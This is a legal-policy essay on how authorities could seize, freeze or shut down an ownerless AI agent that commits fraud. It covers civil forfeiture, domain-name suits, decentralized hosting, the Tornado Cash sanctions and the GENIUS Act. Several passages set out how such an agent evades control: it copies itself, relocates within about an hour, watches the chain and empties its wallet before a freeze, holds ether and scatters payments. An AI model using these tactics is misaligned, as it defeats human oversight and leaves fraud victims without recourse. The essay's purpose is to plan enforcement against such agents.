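### A civil forfeiture from warrant to judgment

Civil forfeiture is the main way the US government uses in rem actions today. The U.S. Code and *Rule G. Forfeiture Actions in Rem*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, set out the steps.

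1. Prosecutors choose a statutory ground. The government can take the proceeds of many crimes, including hacking and wire fraud, and any property involved in money laundering.
2. They ask a judge for a seizure warrant and must show probable cause, as they would for a search. A judge in one district can issue a warrant for property in another.
3. They file a complaint that describes the property "with reasonable particularity" and publish a notice, typically on an official website for at least 30 days. They must also write to anyone who appears to have a possible claim.
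4. People with an interest in the property can file a claim. Somebody who received no letter has 60 days from the first day of web publication.
5. If nobody files a claim, the government asks the court for a default judgment, which gives it title. If somebody does, the government has to prove at trial that the property is more likely than not forfeitable.

The judgment comes at least two months after publication, but the agent loses the property at the second step. If the government does not possess the property, the judge can also issue any order needed to prevent its use in a crime. A judge could use that power to make a host keep a machine switched off during the case.

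An agency can usually complete the forfeiture of property worth up to $500,000 without a court judgment if nobody files a claim. The example agent's $11,520 reserve is far below that limit.

An AI agent could not lawfully contest these proceedings. A claimant must state an interest in the property and sign under penalty of perjury, and the government may send written questions about the claimant's identity and connection to the property. An agent might file a claim under an invented name, but it would have trouble keeping up the pretence when questioned.

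The weak point is the statutory ground for forfeiture, because the government has to show that a fraud happened, even though it does not have to name or convict a fraudster. This raises the same intent problem as John Doe suits. If no human meant to defraud anyone, a claimant could argue that there was no crime and therefore no proceeds. If nobody files a claim, nobody will make that argument, but the judge can still refuse a default judgment if the alleged facts don't amount to a ground for forfeiture. Congress could solve this by passing a law, modelled on the 1819 statute, that makes money and machines forfeitable because of what the software using them did.

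### A server, a domain name and a wallet

A rented server belongs to the host, who has usually done nothing wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* explains that an owner's innocence is no defense to civil forfeiture unless a statute makes it one. Congress has done so for most federal cases, and owners keep their property if they did not know about the illegal use, or if they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they knew. A large cloud machine may also serve several customers. The agent has only some data and unexpired rental time there, so forfeiture adds little to an ordinary warrant for a copy of the disk and a request that the host close the account.

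Forfeiture works better when the missing operator, or the agent itself, bought the server. Some data centres rent floor space to customers who install their own machines. The government could seize such a machine, publish a notice, and own it a few months later.

A domain name is easier to seize. Officers serve the warrant on the registry, which redirects the name to a government server, as the registries did in the Coreflood case. The agent loses the website and email addresses under that name, but it keeps running and can register another name within minutes.

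A wallet is harder to seize, because the tokens exist only as entries on a ledger and only somebody with the key can move them. A warrant authorizes officers to take the tokens but does not give them the key. For stablecoins, officers can go to the issuer instead, and some issuers have cancelled frozen tokens and issued the same amount to the government. Bitcoin has no issuer, so even if a court gave the government title to an agent's bitcoin, the government could not spend it without the key.

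If only the agent has the key to the money, that key may exist only in the memory of a trusted execution environment, and unplugging the machine could destroy it. Neither the agent nor its victims could then get the money. Officers should therefore have the stablecoins frozen before anyone cuts the power. If nobody can freeze the tokens, officers may have to choose between stopping the agent now and trying to recover the money.

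Some of the money in the example agent's wallet may not be forfeitable as proceeds. Whatever remains of its creator's original deposit did not come from a crime, and the government would have to separate it from the victims' money. The money-laundering ground is wider because it covers property "involved in" a laundering transaction, but laundering also requires a person who knew the money came from a crime.

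### Suing a domain name when nobody can find its owner

Congress has already created one modern in rem action for cases where the owner can't be found. In the 1990s, people registered domain names that contained other people's trademarks and offered to sell them at high prices. A 1999 law lets the trademark owner sue the registrant or, if no registrant can be sued, the domain name itself under 15 U.S.C. 1125(d)(2).

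The court has to find either that it has no power over the registrant or that the trademark owner looked for the registrant without success. *Fleetboston Financial Corp. v. Fleetbostonfinancial. Com* (2001), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, sets out what an adequate search involves. The trademark owner must write to the postal and email addresses that the registrant gave the registrar, and publish a notice if the court orders it. These steps count as formal service, even if nobody reads the messages.

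*Cable News Network LP, LLLP v. Cnnews.com* (2001), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, shows how notice works when the owner is abroad. A FedEx package to the registrants' listed address came back undeliverable. CNN then published its notice for five consecutive days in three Hong Kong newspapers, two in Chinese and one in English.

The judgment affects only the domain name, and the most a plaintiff can get is the name's cancellation or transfer. The court in *Harrods Limited v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* stressed that it could not impose personal liability on a registrant who was not before it.

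Courts have been strict about where suits against domain names are filed. A domain name has no physical location, so the statute places it in the district of the company or other authority that registered it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2002) reported that the toy company Mattel sued 57 names in New York, including princessbarbie.com, and that the court dismissed the case because Mattel had filed it in the wrong district. Another trademark owner, Vizer, sued in Washington, D.C., because ICANN, the body that manages the domain name system, had an office there. Nobody appeared to defend the name, but the judge refused a default judgment because ICANN does not itself register names, according to Finnegan's *Summer 2012 Issue* (2012). The government could not assume it would win easily against an ownerless agent just because nobody opposed it.

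If an AI agent set up a website imitating a bank's, the bank could already bring this action against the site's domain name. It could have the name transferred within months without proving who or what had registered it. However, only a trademark owner can sue, and the action does not affect any money the agent has taken.

### Where the thing is, and whether anyone owns it

Before it can do anything else, the court must settle where the thing is.

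| What a court might take | Where it is | Who can carry out the order | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server | Where the machine stands | The host, or officers with a warrant | The copy on that machine |
| The agent's copy of the model weights | On each disk that holds a copy | Whoever controls that disk | That copy only |
| A domain name | The district of the registrar or registry | The registrar or registry | Its addresses under that name |
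| Stablecoins | Unsettled | The issuer | Its money |
| Tokens without an issuer | Unsettled | Whoever has the key | Nothing, if only the agent has the key |

Norton Rose Fulbright's *In rem and quasi in rem jurisdiction in digital assets disputes* (2025) discusses whether courts have this kind of power over digital assets, a question that had recently come before the Delaware Court of Chancery. A court could locate a token where its owner lives, where the key is, or where the issuer has its office. The owner's home is no help when there is no owner, and the key's location is often impossible to establish. Locating stablecoins at the issuer would follow the logic of the domain-name statute, which bases jurisdiction on the location of the company that can change the record. Congress has made a similar rule for bank deposits. If someone deposits forfeitable money in a foreign bank that has an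 account at an American one, US law treats the money as being in the American account.

In rem powers also cover only certain kinds of things. The Australian Federal Court set aside the arrest of the Seaeye Leopard, an unmanned underwater vehicle, because it was not a "ship" under the Admiralty Act. Carey, in *Can a Remotely-Operated Underwater Vehicle (ROV) Be Arrested?*, treats the case as an early sign of the problems autonomous vessels will cause in maritime law. A program on a rented server is even less like a ship, so admiralty law would not cover it either.

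It is also uncertain whether software that nobody owns is property. A federal appeals court ruled in the Tornado Cash case that smart contracts nobody can alter are not property that the Treasury can block under sanctions law. An agent's copy of an open-weight model, by contrast, is a file on somebody's disk, and the model's developer may hold a copyright in the weights. But the file is worth almost nothing, because anyone can download the same one.

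Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that the law should use two old property rules to assign owners to untraceable AI agents. Under accession, a thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, as beavers may belong to the owner of the land they live on. Under first possession, a thing belongs to whoever captures it first, as most wild animals do. Fagan would give an untraceable agent on a firm's private server to the firm. An agent on a large public cloud would go to the first person to gain decrypted access to it, because the cloud company did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

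Fagan argues that automatic government ownership would achieve nothing, because the government controls nothing until somebody has secured the code, and without competitors it would have little reason to hurry. For malicious agents that hide well, Fagan suggests bounties. Officials could also try to secure the code, and if they did so first, nobody would collect the bounty. Fagan acknowledges that bounty hunters would risk prosecution for hacking under current law, which legislators would have to change.

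These rules are better at putting stray software to use than at stopping it. The first person to capture an agent might keep it running, though the government could then order that person to stop. Copying is a bigger problem, because capturing one copy leaves the others uncontrolled, and a bounty for each copy would also reward anyone who secretly made more. Fagan does allow that control of a malicious agent could go to a cloud host that can easily quarantine or delete it. This exception matters more than the general rule to a government trying to halt the agent.

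### Proposals to put AI agents on the same footing as ships

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, contains the most developed proposal. They imagine a system that pays for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. They would let a court treat it as maritime law treats a ship. A judgment could lead to the seizure of the agent's working capital or the "arrest" of its core software. They doubt that requiring every agent to have a human owner would be enough, because owners die and others hide behind anonymous companies.

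Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that copying is the central difficulty. A person can't easily change their face or reputation, but an agent facing a penalty can clone itself and obtain new credentials. They propose that agents need a registered title to do business. A court would seize the title, which, unlike the software, exists in only one copy, and well-behaved agents and companies would refuse to deal with an agent that had lost it. This could work well for agents that want to trade openly. The example agent has never registered, runs its own copy of a model and pays hosts that don't vet their customers, so a court would have no title to take from it.

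Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) see identification as the first hurdle to accountability, because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. In a forfeiture case, the government would face this problem when describing the property. If it identified the defendant by a digital fingerprint of its model weights, the description would also fit the identical files of thousands of harmless users of the same open-weight model. The complaint would therefore have to specify machines, accounts and wallets, and the government would have to amend it whenever the agent moved.

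Another objection is that AI systems make poor defendants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers legal personhood for them problematic, partly because they have no bodies or feelings through which a penalty could make them obey. That is a good argument against trying to punish an agent. It has less force against an in rem action, in which the thing is "itself sued instead of a sentient person", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia put it in *The J. W. French* (1882). Such an action does not depend on the thing responding to a penalty. Leibo and colleagues do hope that agents with property would behave better for fear of losing it, which is the most speculative part of their proposal. But a seizure takes away an agent's money even if the prospect of losing it does not change the agent's behavior.

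Nothing in current US law closely matches the proposals for court proceedings against an AI system's software or hardware. Legal responsibility for AI agents generally falls on the people and companies behind them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

### Due process and the abuse of forfeiture

Gorsuch's opinion came in a case about a car that Halima Culley had bought for her son. Alabama police arrested him for possessing marijuana and took the car, and she waited 20 months to get it back. The Supreme Court ruled that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate, earlier hearing on whether the police may keep the property in the meantime. Officers can seize movable property before any hearing because somebody might hide or move it, but they must normally give the owner of land or a building a hearing first. An official could therefore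 seize a server without warning but would usually need a hearing before seizing the data centre.

Federal forfeitures brought in $2.5 billion in 2018, and by some reports up to 80% of civil forfeitures involve no criminal conviction. In the federal system and 32 states, the proceeds go to law enforcement agencies' budgets. Gorsuch and the dissenting Justice Sonia Sotomayor both described how this affects policing. For example, some police officers reportedly pose as drug dealers instead of buyers, because they can keep a buyer's cash but not a dealer's drugs.

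The same incentive would distort the pursuit of AI agents. An agency that kept what it seized would look for agents with a lot of money, though an agent's wealth indicates little about how dangerous it is. The agency would have little financial reason to pursue a worm-like agent that spreads through hospitals and owns nothing. It might also seize the earnings of an agent that had done honest work, hoping that its customers would not contest the seizure because lawyers would cost more than they could recover.

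Gorsuch questioned why the government should use forfeiture when it can find the wrongdoer and take them to court. It can't do that with an ownerless agent, so such a case is closer to the old piracy cases he described than the seizure of Culley's car was. Congress could limit the action to such cases by borrowing from the domain-name statute and allowing it only after a genuine search for an owner has failed. Any money recovered should go to victims, which the U.S. Code already permits but usually leaves to the Attorney General to decide.

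Notice by publication would still not reach most owners, since few of them read government forfeiture websites. An heir might learn that an agent exists only after the 60 days had passed. This problem is easier to fix for software than for a car or a ship, because officials can keep an exact copy of the agent, sealed and switched off, and return it years later if someone proves a right to it.

### Removing a danger without deciding whose it is

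Forfeiture changes who owns something, but a government facing a dangerous agent mainly wants to stop it. Older public-health law addresses that problem directly through summary abatement, which lets officials remove a public nuisance without going to court first.

In 1906 Chicago health inspectors demanded that a cold-storage company hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company refused, and the city blocked deliveries to its warehouse. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908) the Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy such food without a hearing, because the danger was immediate and the owner could sue afterwards. If the food had been wholesome, the officials would have to pay for it.

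Abatement avoids the problem of proving intent, which arises in both John Doe suits and forfeitures. The inspectors had to show only that the poultry was dangerous, not that anyone had committed a crime or meant any harm. An inspector could likewise establish that a program was breaking into computers or copying itself without permission, even if the program's history was unknown.

Officials can use this power only if a statute or ordinance authorizes them to act against that kind of danger, and none covers AI agents. In *Lawton v. Steele* (1894) the Supreme Court let New York officials destroy illegal fishing nets worth about $15 each, but it suggested that they would need a court's approval to destroy something valuable. Deleting an agent's copy of an open-weight model should fall easily within that limit, especially if officials keep a copy. Officials would normally need a warrant to enter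 a data centre against the owner's will, except in an emergency, though most hosts would probably cooperate.

Shipwreck law goes further by settling who removes the wreck and who pays. Under the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, the owner of a vessel that sinks in a navigable channel must remove it. If the wreck blocks the channel for more than 30 days, or the owner has clearly abandoned it, the government can break it up or sell it, and in an emergency it can act at once. The government tries to recover the cost from the owner. If there is no owner to pay, it can recover only the wreck's scrap value, and taxpayers cover the rest.

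Congress created a similar scheme for hazardous waste in 1980. Under the Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a leaking site and then charge those responsible. Many sites are orphans because the companies that polluted them no longer exist. A trust fund, financed partly by taxes on the chemical and petroleum industries, can pay to clean those up. The EPA can start work before it finds the polluter, and it doesn't have to prove that the polluter meant any harm.

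Unlike forfeiture, a scheme like this would make a particular agency responsible for agents that nobody claims, and it would pay for the work even when an agent has no money to seize. Cloud companies and model developers could finance the fund, as the chemical industry helps to finance Superfund, although developers of harmless models would object to paying for other people's agents. Congress should not copy Superfund's liability rules, which can make the current owner of a site pay for pollution that somebody else caused, because hosts would not report agents if they expected to be billed for doing so.

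Unlike waste drums or sunken ships, an AI agent can leave as soon as it detects an inspection. A 30-day wait or a public notice before removal would therefore give it a chance to leave. Officials would need to use the emergency version of the removal power and act on every known copy at about the same time.

The fund could also pay hosts to switch an agent off, which might work where an order would fail. The example agent spends $384 a day on rent, so compensating all its hosts for a full month would cost $11,520. That is less than the government would spend on even a simple lawsuit, and private owners in other countries could accept the money even if no court had power over them. The hosts would have to believe the offer was genuine, and officials would have to find them before the agent used the rest of its reserve to rent machines from somebody else.

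## Agents hosted on decentralized networks

The example agent rents some of its chips from private owners in three countries, and few of the powers described so far would reach those owners. Decentralized hosting is storage or computing that many independent machines supply, and no company can remove a customer from all of them. Engineers designed these networks to keep working when participants drop out, so losing a participant to a court order affects the network no more than losing one to a power cut. An order to one participant still has some effect on the agent, but the size of the effect depends on which part of the agent that participant supplies.

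### The parts of a decentralized agent

An agent that expects to lose machines needs somewhere to keep its model weights, code and notes. On IPFS, the best-known peer-to-peer storage network, users request a file by an identifier calculated from its contents, and any computer that holds the file can answer. As Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy*, changing the file changes the identifier, so an agent can check that a stranger's copy is genuine. If a court makes one company delete its copy, the same identifier still retrieves the file as long as another computer on the network has it.

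People often pay a single company to keep their files on IPFS. One such company, Infura, set 15 August 2026 as the closing date for its service. Filecoin's *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026), a notice from a rival storage network, warned that every link through Infura's gateways would break and that anyone using Infura as a backup had to move the files in time. An order to a company like Infura could therefore do real damage to an agent that had not stored its files elsewhere. Investigators can also trace the computers that hold a file, because IPFS computers announce which files they hold and anyone can look up their addresses. An agent can avoid this by changing one byte of the file, which gives the file a new code.

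Markets for computing power work similarly. In Xu's design, owners list their chips and prices on a blockchain, agents bid from their own wallets, and a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written) matches owners with agents and handles payment. When a court orders one owner to unplug a machine, the copy on that machine stops, but the agent can then bid for another. If its weights take up 500 gigabytes and the new machine downloads one gigabit per second, the agent is running again after about 67 minutes, so orders that arrive a day apart would hardly slow it.

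Some services that look decentralized have a company behind them. One is Venice.ai, an account-free seller that Hu and Long describe. An agent that relied on Venice.ai would lose its model if a court got the company to cut the agent off, although the agent could then look for another supplier.

Smart contracts are the hardest part of these agents to remove. About 7,500 computers maintain the Ethereum blockchain, and each keeps the same ledger, so an order to one doesn't affect the rest. An order to the developers also achieves nothing if they gave up the power to alter the contract. But running a large language model on Ethereum itself would be far too expensive, so the model runs on ordinary chips, and the contract holds money or pays bills under fixed rules. The contract acts only when somebody sends it a transaction. If officials stopped every machine that ran the model, the contract would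 still exist, but the agent could no longer send it instructions.

The last part is the trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a processor that Nous Research's social-media agent used. As with that agent, an order to hand over the keys would fail, but an order to shut down the machine would work. The agent can continue elsewhere only if it has already copied its keys to another sealed machine. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

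In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets sealed inside recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to a running machine, which police would have with a warrant and a cooperative host. They might recover an agent's wallet key this way before cutting the power, but a seizure plan should not depend on it.

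Of these four parts, only the computing has to run whenever the agent acts. The owners of the chips are therefore the most useful people for a government to find, even on a network designed to run without any one of them.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from, was the main test of enforcement against a program that nobody can switch off. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret code. Later, the user proves they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and withdraws the same amount to a new address. Observers can see the deposits and withdrawals but can't match them. A pool hides each user better when more people use it.

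The developers could update the pools at first. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, alleging that criminals, including North Korea's Lazarus Group of hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with its website or 37 listed contracts. The contracts kept running, but the main website went offline and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 held at those addresses.

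Use fell sharply. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared Ethereum activity before and after the announcement, using data up to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and weekly withdrawals from about 1,093 to 341, a 72% fall in total transactions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) followed three blockchains until June 2025 and found that activity on each fell by more than 90% within a month. The second figure is probably higher because it compares the weeks after the sanctions with a busy period, while the Fed study averages over years.

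The studies also seem to differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues report that Ethereum's pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before. Both findings can be true if the largest pool, which held most of the money, lost more than the smaller ones gained. Large depositors had the most to lose from both breaking US law and using a pool too small to hide them.

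Sanctions made the decentralized privacy tool Tornado Cash much less useful but didn't stop it. Cristodaro and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that legal and reputational signals alone can disable such a tool. Their own data show a few hundred transactions a week on Ethereum three years after the sanctions, and they didn't count copies of Tornado Cash that other people launched.

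Such a measure would probably affect an ownerless agent less than it affected Tornado Cash, which needs many users to work and can lose them if they fear prosecution. The example agent doesn't fear prosecution or need other people to use its software. It does need hosts willing to take its money, though, and fear of prosecution can deter them as it deterred Tornado Cash's users.

### Why excluding transactions only delayed them

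The Treasury's list also put pressure on the companies that decide which transactions go into Ethereum's ledger. Specialist firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks. Relays pass the blocks to proposers, who are chosen at random to add the next block and usually pick the one that pays them most. A builder or relay that leaves out every transaction involving a listed address enforces the sanctions without changing the contract.

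About 80% of Ethereum blocks in November 2022 were counted as complying with US Treasury sanctions, but the share later fell to 27%, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. The 80% figure overstates how well the sanctions were enforced, because it counts blocks from relays that had promised to comply. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every one of those relays had let some forbidden transactions through. All of them were also slow to update their filters when the Treasury revised its list on 8 November 2022, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the block-building market.

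Even if 80% of blocks had actually excluded a transaction, the delay would have been short. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if a share f of blocks excludes a transaction and proposers are chosen at random, the average wait is 12/(1 − f) seconds. That is about 16 seconds at 27%, one minute at 80% and 20 minutes at 99%. The average wait exceeds a day only when about 99.99% of blocks exclude the transaction, so a few firms that refuse to filter can get it through.

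After a trial judge ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, several large builders began to exclude Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still contained them. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that the two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, never stopped accepting blocks with these transactions. Those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees, so the proposers did not accept them for the money.

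This dependence on a few firms worries Ethereum's engineers. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) reports that two builders assembled over 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025. It proposes that a builder who ignores a list of waiting transactions should forfeit the entire block reward. If Ethereum adopts something like this, filtering at this level will become even less useful to governments, though they would lose little because it has only ever delayed transactions by minutes.

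A complete blockade would also require proposers to refuse to build on any block that contained a forbidden transaction. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign of that.

### The Van Loon ruling

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury and lost at first. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the trial judge deferred to the Treasury's view that the contracts were property, and found that the collective of token holders behind Tornado Cash had an interest in them because the contracts generated revenue.

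The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The sanctions relied on IEEPA, an emergency-powers law that covers "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be ownable and that an owner can normally exclude others. Nobody can exclude anyone from the unalterable pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

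The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts and services, both of which its regulations define as property. The regulations cover "contracts of any nature", but a contract needs two parties, and the pools had no second party. Willett took "services" to mean human effort, whereas the pools were tools. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett answered that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, but Tornado Cash's developers could not shut down the pools even if they wanted to keep North Korea out.

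Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions power and left it to Congress to close the gap. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could list. Its reasoning also doesn't protect contracts that somebody can still update or disconnect, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) expected developers to take that distinction seriously. The ruling gives developers a reason to destroy a program's off switch, because doing so puts the program beyond the reach of sanctions that might apply if they kept it. That incentive would work against a legislature that wanted fewer ownerless agents.

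Most of an agent would still fall outside the ruling's protection. Its model runs on a machine that somebody owns and can unplug, like the vending machine, and its stablecoins are a claim on a company. The ruling protects only contracts that nobody can change, and those contracts can't reason or act on their own.

### Delisting and the prosecutions

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, before the lower court had carried out the appeals court's decision. The following month the lower court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Cristodaro and colleagues saw little or no rebound by June. Sanctions that a court found illegal had thus done lasting damage, which suggests that a later court ruling may not be an adequate remedy.

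Lifting the sanctions didn't end the cases against the people who wrote the software. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court gave little weight to his argument that he could not control the contracts, since he had helped design them that way. He appealed, and left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025.

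US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023. Semenov was still at large when Storm went on trial in New York. On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, which left prosecutors free to retry him on those charges. Storm asked the judge to set aside the conviction. Later in August a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime.

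These cases may deter people from releasing software they can't recall. The cases have not stopped the pools, because imprisoning a developer does not restore their power to shut the pools down. Prosecuting whoever launched the example agent would not stop it either, for the same reason.

### How Ethereum reversed The DAO

Ethereum's users once reversed the effects of a program that nobody could stop. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and in the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether into a separate contract. Nobody could edit the program, but its rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

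Some developers proposed a milder change that would have made Ethereum's computers ignore the attacker's transactions. They dropped it after finding that it would expose the network to cheap attacks. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that takes effect only for those who install new software. In an informal vote, holders of 87% of the ether voted were in favour, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved The DAO's money, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could claim refunds.

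A minority rejected the change on principle and continued the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether. Hu and Fangting cite the episode to show that halting even one rogue contract required a contested change to the entire network.

A fork like the one that reversed the DAO theft would be harder to use against an agent. The DAO's money was stuck, whereas an agent could read about the proposed fork and move its funds the same day. Ethereum is also much larger now, and companies that issue stablecoins would have great influence over the result because they would have to decide which version of the ledger to honour. A fork also changes only balances and contracts, so it can't stop a model running on rented chips.

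Smaller networks can act faster. In October 2022 the operators of BNB Smart Chain, which the exchange Binance created, halted the whole network for several hours after a theft. In May 2025 the operators of Sui, another blockchain, refused transactions from a thief's addresses and then voted to recover about $162 million. These networks have few enough operators that someone can contact them all. On BNB Smart Chain only approved builders may submit blocks, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), so a filter there could come much closer to blocking every targeted transaction. An agent that keeps its money on such a chain is more exposed to these measures than it may appear.

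### Where governments still have a hold

Stablecoin issuers are the strongest point of control. Circle and Tether, the two largest, can each freeze the tokens at an address by adding it to a list in their token's contract. Circle froze the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses immediately, while Tether declined to do so without a request from law enforcement.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers licensed in the United States to have the technical means to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer" of their tokens, and to obey lawful orders to do so. It takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. An order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review. US exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can also comply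 with such orders and does.

The act creates no new grounds for freezing an agent's money. Officials still need a warrant, a sanctions listing or some other legal power, and still face the difficulties over intent and foreign ownership described earlier. Because the definition refers to a "final" order, an issuer might argue that a judge's temporary order doesn't count. Few would probably do so, since issuers already often cooperate with the police.

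Exchanges are the next point of control. Hosts pay for electricity in ordinary money, so most of them eventually sell the cryptocurrency they earn. An exchange can refuse coins that came from a listed address, and a host who has had one payment refused will be wary of the customer who sent it. But refusing every coin that has ever passed through a listed address also hurts people who never chose to receive one, because, as Willett noted, anyone can send cryptocurrency to an address without the recipient's consent. An agent could make a blocklist unworkable by scattering small payments among thousands of strangers.

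Gateways, the websites and services that connect people to a blockchain, were important against Tornado Cash because most people don't know how to use a contract directly. An agent can use a contract without a gateway by running its own connection to the network. Closing a gateway would do more to protect an agent's victims, by making it harder for them to reach its fake websites or send it money.

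Intel, AMD and other makers of sealed processors sign the certificates that prove a sealed area is genuine, and they can revoke them. Officials have hardly used this power. If a maker revoked a machine's certificate, an agent on that machine would keep running but could no longer prove that nobody had tampered with it. Customers who trusted the agent only because of that proof might leave, and other sealed machines might refuse its keys, which would keep it from moving. Revocation would do nothing to an agent that commits fraud and never needed to prove its honesty. Revoking the certificates for a whole processor model would also hurt banks and hospitals that use the same chips.

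Large node operators, finally, can delay an agent's payments on Ethereum and possibly stop them on a smaller chain.

Qu and colleagues argue that central control of this kind affects how common self-supporting agents are but cannot eliminate them. They propose focusing enforcement on an agent's assets, with powers to freeze or seize its funds, and keeping some liability for anyone who materially helps to deploy it or benefits from its deployment, especially if required safeguards are missing. That seems right about money, but the agent also needs machines to keep running. If officials know where those machines are, going to the hosts is still quicker.

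### Freezing the example agent's money

The example agent has $11,520 in stablecoins and pays $384 a day for eight chips, so it can run for 30 days. If the issuer freezes its wallet, it can run only for the time it has already paid for. With hourly billing the agent stops within an hour, and with daily billing within a day. If it paid its hosts a week in advance, it has up to seven days to find new money.

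The freeze covers only one address. The agent can create another wallet in seconds and tell its next victims to pay there, so the issuer has to keep watching for new addresses. If the issuer's staff have to approve a freeze in public transactions, an agent that monitors the blockchain may see it coming and could empty the wallet first. A cautious agent would hold part of its reserve in a currency with no issuer, such as ether or bitcoin. The table assumes daily billing and no further price changes except where stated.

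| The agent's money when the issuer freezes its stablecoins | How long it runs |
|---|---|
| All in stablecoins, no new income | Up to 1 day |
| Half in ether, no new income | 15 days |
| All in ether, no new income | 30 days |
| All in ether, whose price then falls by 20% | 24 days |
| All in stablecoins, then $100 a day in ether | Indefinitely, on two chips |
| All in stablecoins, then $384 a day in ether | Indefinitely, on all eight chips |

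The last two rows assume that the first day's income arrives before the prepaid rent runs out. Two chips may be too few for the agent's current model, so it might have to switch to a smaller one, which would make its scams less convincing. Some agents need much less. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day, which is about a quarter of a $100 daily income.

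An agent that earns in ether therefore loses only the stablecoins it holds when they are frozen, and it can keep running. However, its reserve rises and falls with the price of ether, and it must exchange ether to pay hosts that accept only stablecoins. Automated exchanges on the blockchain will do that for a small fee, about $1.15 a day at 0.3%. The bigger handicap is that few fraud victims own ether. Most would have to buy it on an exchange, which can warn them or block the payment. Like ether, some stablecoins have no company behind them. Liquity's LUSD, for example, is issued by contracts that nobody can alter, so nobody could be served with an order under the GENIUS Act.

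Qu and colleagues distinguish copies of an agent that share one wallet from copies that each have their own. If the copies share a wallet, a single freeze order would cut off all of them. If each has its own, officials would have to freeze every wallet, because any copy they missed could pay for more copies.

### The case for systems that nobody can censor

People who build and defend these networks mostly aim to keep them neutral, not to protect criminals. MEV Watch, a site that tracks which relays filter transactions, urges Ethereum's operators to stop using those relays for the sake of a "credibly neutral base layer". On this view, the ledger should process every valid transaction and leave the police and courts to judge people. A network that can block a money launderer at the US government's request can also block a dissident at another government's request, and the engineers who install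 the filter will not control who uses it later.

The plaintiffs in *Van Loon* had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale began using it after somebody linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. On a public ledger, anyone who knows a person's cryptocurrency address can see what it holds. According to Willett's figures, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. The rest had no known ties to it, which is consistent with a large amount of lawful use. Some proposers accepted lower fees and kept including Tornado Cash transactions, which is some evidence that they hold the principle sincerely.

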